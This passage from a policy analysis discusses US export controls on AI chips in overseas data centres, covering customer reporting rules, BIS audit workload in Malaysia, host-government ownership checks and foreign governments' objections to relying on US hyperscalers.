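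In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule closer to the banking model, which would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. There is no public sign that it finished the rule. A version for overseas data centres could require operators to report within 30 days when they can't establish who owns a large customer, when a third party pays a customer's bill, or when two supposedly unrelated customers exchange a lot of data. Congress would probably have to authorise this version, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers can tell the government about their customers.

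Banking also shows the risk of too many reports. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. A report may be useful even if the bank never hears back, and the institute wants lighter rules, but banks clearly have a reason to report too much. This should be less of a problem with GPUs, because few customers rent enough to matter. A threshold at half the November limit, or 6,000,000 TPP, would cover only customers with at least 380 H100s and so exclude nearly all customers.

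Treasury itself has come to rely more on the banks. In March 2025 it began requiring only foreign entities to report their owners, and cited banks' continuing customer checks as one factor reducing the risk, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Narrows Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting to Foreign Entities* (2025). A company formed in Delaware therefore no longer has to report its owners, even if they are abroad. This removed a source that BIS could have used to check whether a company claiming the exclusion, or a reseller renting from a hyperscaler, was really American.

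### The operators left outside

Malaysia, one of the five countries, had approved 117 data centre projects when the November rule appeared, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Some belong to American companies, others may never open, and many may not hold AI chips. Checking the hardware at all 117 once a year would take BIS about 700 days of work in Malaysia alone, or 13 officials each spending a quarter of their time. Full audits would take 106 officials, each also spending a quarter of their time.

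Locally owned sites need more visits than sites run by US hyperscalers, and more attention per GPU. BIS has to learn who each owner is before it can judge the owner's customers, and it can't assume that different companies keep comparable records.

Host governments could take over some of the ownership checks. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) suggested helping Malaysia screen the owners of its many new data centre companies for Chinese Communist involvement. This would be especially worthwhile because Malaysian officials can demand local company records that BIS can only request. It would work less well where the real owner hides behind a nominee in a third country.

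Malaysia has shown that it can act on its own. Its authorities intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers declared as electrical components and bound from one Asian country to another, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment was worth almost as much as all the diverted shipments that C4ADS documented over three years. As far as is known, a hyperscaler's internal controls would not have stopped it, because the servers were only passing through Malaysia.

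The exclusion could also change who owns the hardware. A Malaysian company that can't get GPUs quickly may rent its building to Microsoft or Oracle instead. BIS would then have fewer unfamiliar operators to supervise, but it would depend even more on a few large ones, and on landlords that never applied to BIS for approval.

### Why other governments object

American courts can compel US hyperscalers to hand over records, which is why BIS likes them and foreign governments are wary of depending on them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider generally must hand over data it controls if it receives a valid American order, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened.

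Governments also worry about losing service. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft disputed that it had cut off services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. If BIS threatened a hyperscaler's access to chips to put pressure on its host country, other governments would have another reason to make the same choice.

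In Southeast Asia, the objection is partly about competition. The exclusion gives American companies an advantage over local ones in Malaysia, where data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company tied to the data centre industry, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), but a one-day fall reflects investors' fears more than the rule's eventual cost.

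Official reactions were restrained. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, though he was still seeking clarification from Washington and waiting for formal notice of the requirements. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting the affected companies and "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Neither government can easily refuse, because their data centres have few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

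Host governments may have more choice of chips later. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. Huawei's chips were then weaker than American ones and in short supply, so switching to them was not much of a threat. If they improve, a government that resents American operators could fill a data centre with Huawei chips, which the company would have no reason to let BIS inspect.
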